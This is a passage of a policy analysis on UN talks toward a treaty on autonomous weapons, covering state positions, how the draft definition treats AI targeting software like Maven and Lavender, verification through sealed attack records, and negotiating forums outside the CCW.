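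Support for negotiating a treaty has grown. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the group's draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). By August 2026, more than 70 had done so, including 66 parties to the CCW (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. A year earlier, 156 had backed a resolution that asked CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

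These votes aren't binding, and at least 35 of the 163 states are outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties. Voting for negotiations is also a smaller commitment than accepting a particular ban.

### What the governments want

States disagree mainly over whether existing law is enough. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Israel has argued in past sessions that existing law is adequate and that autonomous weapons may help armies comply with it.

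The United States was more positive about further work. It asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions, and for subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wants states to share information voluntarily about how they apply the law. These measures could improve national practice, but they do not commit the United States to accepting new prohibitions.

India wants the group to continue its deliberations and compare how countries apply the principles they have agreed. It warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states "inhabit different security realities". In other words, a state with armed rivals on its borders may judge the risk of giving up a weapon differently from one without them.

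China's position is less clear. It told the meeting that it supports the "continuous development of rules" and wants a mandate that everyone can accept. Human Rights Watch listed it in 2021 among the states calling for a treaty, but the treaty China wanted would cover only the use of the weapons, leaving countries free to develop and build them. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed prohibiting only "unacceptable" systems, which had to meet five conditions. One was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so a state could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch.

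Austria told those who want more discussion that another deliberative mandate would settle nothing and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. South Africa asked for a clear mandate to negotiate. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept one that combines binding and voluntary parts. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat the debates of the past ten years.

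Russia and the United States are right that much of the necessary law exists, since current duties forbid attacking a school. But a general duty leaves each army to decide how much testing its weapons need and when a weapon is too unpredictable to use. A treaty could settle both questions for all of them.

### Targets that a person approves

Suppose Maven proposes the shed as a target, an officer approves it and a missile flies to the coordinates. Even if the officer spent only 20 seconds on the decision, neither Maven nor the missile meets the September definition, because Maven doesn't carry out the attack and the missile doesn't select the target.

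The wording used to describe autonomous weapons has changed several times. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that delegates discussed the ICRC's suggestions for the critical functions of an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) then described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target. This could cover a drone that receives its targets from a separate computer, so a state couldn't avoid the rules just by moving the targeting software out of the drone.

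On the final day, In den Bosch recorded how the group understood the definition. Whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. The definition covers a weapon that selects its own targets from within a class, such as all launchers in an area. It may not cover a weapon if the people planning the attack have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

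His explanation leaves a difficult case unresolved. Suppose software lists 200 launchers, an officer approves the whole list after a minute, and drones select which launchers to attack. The officer's state could claim that its personnel had determined a specific group of targets, while critics could reply that the software had determined the group and the officer had only approved it. If the state's interpretation prevails, bulk approval would exempt a largely automated attack from the rules.

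Because the definition emphasizes capability, it probably still covers a weapon that can attack by itself but whose operators have switched on a setting that requires approval. A state would then have to test and review it as an autonomous weapon, which is sensible because a soldier under pressure can switch the setting off.

Applied to the best-known errors, the definition gives these results:

| Case | Who decided on the attack | Covered? |
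|---|---|---|
| People on Lavender's list in Gaza | Officers approved the names | No |
| The school in Minab | Officers approved a site that Maven had recommended | No |
| The Chinese ship | Officers relied on a chatbot's claim | No |
| The car in Kabul | A strike team watching drone video | No |
| The Iranian airliner in 1988 and the British Tornado in 2003 | The crews | Perhaps, because Aegis and Patriot can also fire automatically |
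| The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia | Reportedly the drone, at a place its operators had chosen | Yes, if the reports are right |

The draft would therefore not cover the errors that have killed the most people, or any in which software is known to have supplied a bad record or a false statement. It might have made little difference even in Zaporizhzhia, because the group left out the ICRC's rule limiting targets to military objects, which would have ruled out the attack. The attack was probably unlawful even without that rule.

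This is a weak argument against a treaty, because autonomous weapons are only now reaching the battlefield in numbers and a ban can prevent errors that nobody has yet made. But a government could fully comply with such a treaty while using a program like Lavender, and its citizens might wrongly conclude that the treaty had made its targeting safe.

Negotiators could narrow the gap by specifying that an approval counts as human intervention only if the person has examined evidence for that target and could have refused it. A 20-second approval of a name would then not count, and the software and the weapon together would be classed as an autonomous system. Inspectors would need records of what the person had looked at, and few armies would want to hand over those records.

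States could also apply the elements on testing and understanding to any software that identifies a target, regardless of who approves the attack. However, Human Rights Watch argues that it is a mistake to define and regulate AI as a single weapon in isolation, because armies connect many different systems. It seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons and separate measures for decision-support systems. This approach is probably more practical, because states that resist binding rules for weapons are unlikely to accept them for their intelligence databases.

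### Checking what the software does

Inspectors can count stored missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs human approval to attack, because a software update can let it select its own targets without changing its appearance. Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, as in Zaporizhzhia, but it provides little evidence of whether the drone selected its target without human approval.

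Inspectors could ask for the code, but Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the elements should require a state to share source code or training data, and other governments with arms industries probably agree. An enemy who had the code could look for camouflage that defeats it. Inspectors might not learn enough from the code anyway, because a trained model consists largely of numbers, and nobody can tell from them how it will label a snow-covered lorry. Human Rights Watch notes that formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, are hard to apply to such systems. Inspectors would then have to rely on simulations and field tests, which show only part of how a system behaves.

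It is possible to test a particular version, but establishing a low error rate takes thousands of trials, and the result may no longer apply if the army retrains the model the following week. The treaty would therefore need a rule on which changes require a new test, but the experts couldn't agree on when a modified system needs a new review.

Inspectors could use records of attacks to check human control without seeing a weapon's software. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that weapons keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did. The state would compute a hash of each record and deposit it with an international body. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but even a small change to the file produces a different hash. If an attack later looked suspicious, inspectors could request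 the record, recalculate its hash and confirm that nobody had altered the record since the deposit.

Random checks could also detect violations. Suppose a state carried out 10,000 attacks and no person chose the target in 1 per cent of them. Inspectors who opened 300 records at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

This works only if the state records every attack truthfully. Inspectors can't tell from a hash whether an army forged the record before depositing it or left a drone out of the system. The record would also show that a person pressed a button, and could show how long they looked, but not whether they had thought about it. Few states would open their combat video to inspectors during a war, so the body might have to wait a year or more to see it.

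Some weapons bans work without inspections. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectorate, and no army is known to have made large-scale use of lasers designed to blind people since it was adopted. But armies had few of these lasers and could do without them. They already have thousands of drones, and jamming gives them a strong reason to let the drones select their own targets. A ban on autonomous attacks on people might be easier to monitor than a maximum error rate, because survivors and videos could show a pattern of drones pursuing individuals, although remotely piloted drones could produce the same pattern.

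### Agreements outside the CCW

States that want a treaty could negotiate one without the countries that oppose it. Governments did this with the 1997 treaty on landmines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They could also use the UN General Assembly, which can open negotiations and adopt a text by vote. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus.

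A treaty among willing states could include the ICRC's two bans in full. It would also give manufacturers and banks in those states a reason to avoid the banned weapons. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out of both the landmine and cluster-munition treaties, and they would probably stay out of this one too. Members may also leave when they feel threatened, as some European states recently left the landmine treaty over Russian threats (Al-Monitor, 2026). South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them elsewhere and dividing states further.

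Panama also suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. Opponents couldn't stop the conference from meeting, but in practice adopting the protocol would still take consensus.

Two more years of talks in the CCW make sense if the major powers are likely to accept real limits in 2028. If they only want to delay, supporters of a treaty will lose time while more armies come to depend on autonomous weapons. The supporters could agree on their own text now and take it to the General Assembly in 2028 if the talks fail.

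The most relevant UN process for decision-support systems is a separate one on AI in the military domain. States, companies and campaigners held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 under General Assembly resolution 80/58. The exchanges had no mandate to write rules, but they covered a much wider range of uses than the CCW talks and so could deal with software like Maven. Human Rights Watch asked states there to develop common practices for testing, legal reviews, audits and investigations after attacks.

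The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also cover decision support. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in The Hague in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China didn't. The documents are voluntary, and Human Rights Watch criticises them for abstract language about "responsibility" that may obscure duties states already have under international law.

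It makes the same criticism of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, though not Russia or China. The declaration is more specific than that criticism suggests. States that endorse it promise to test military AI throughout its life, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and train people to understand its limits and resist automation bias. These promises cover software that proposes targets as well as weapons, so on paper they address more of the known errors than the CCW elements do. But no outside body checks whether states keep them. The United States launched the declaration three years before the Minab strike, yet some of its own staff reportedly still expected Maven to flag old intelligence.
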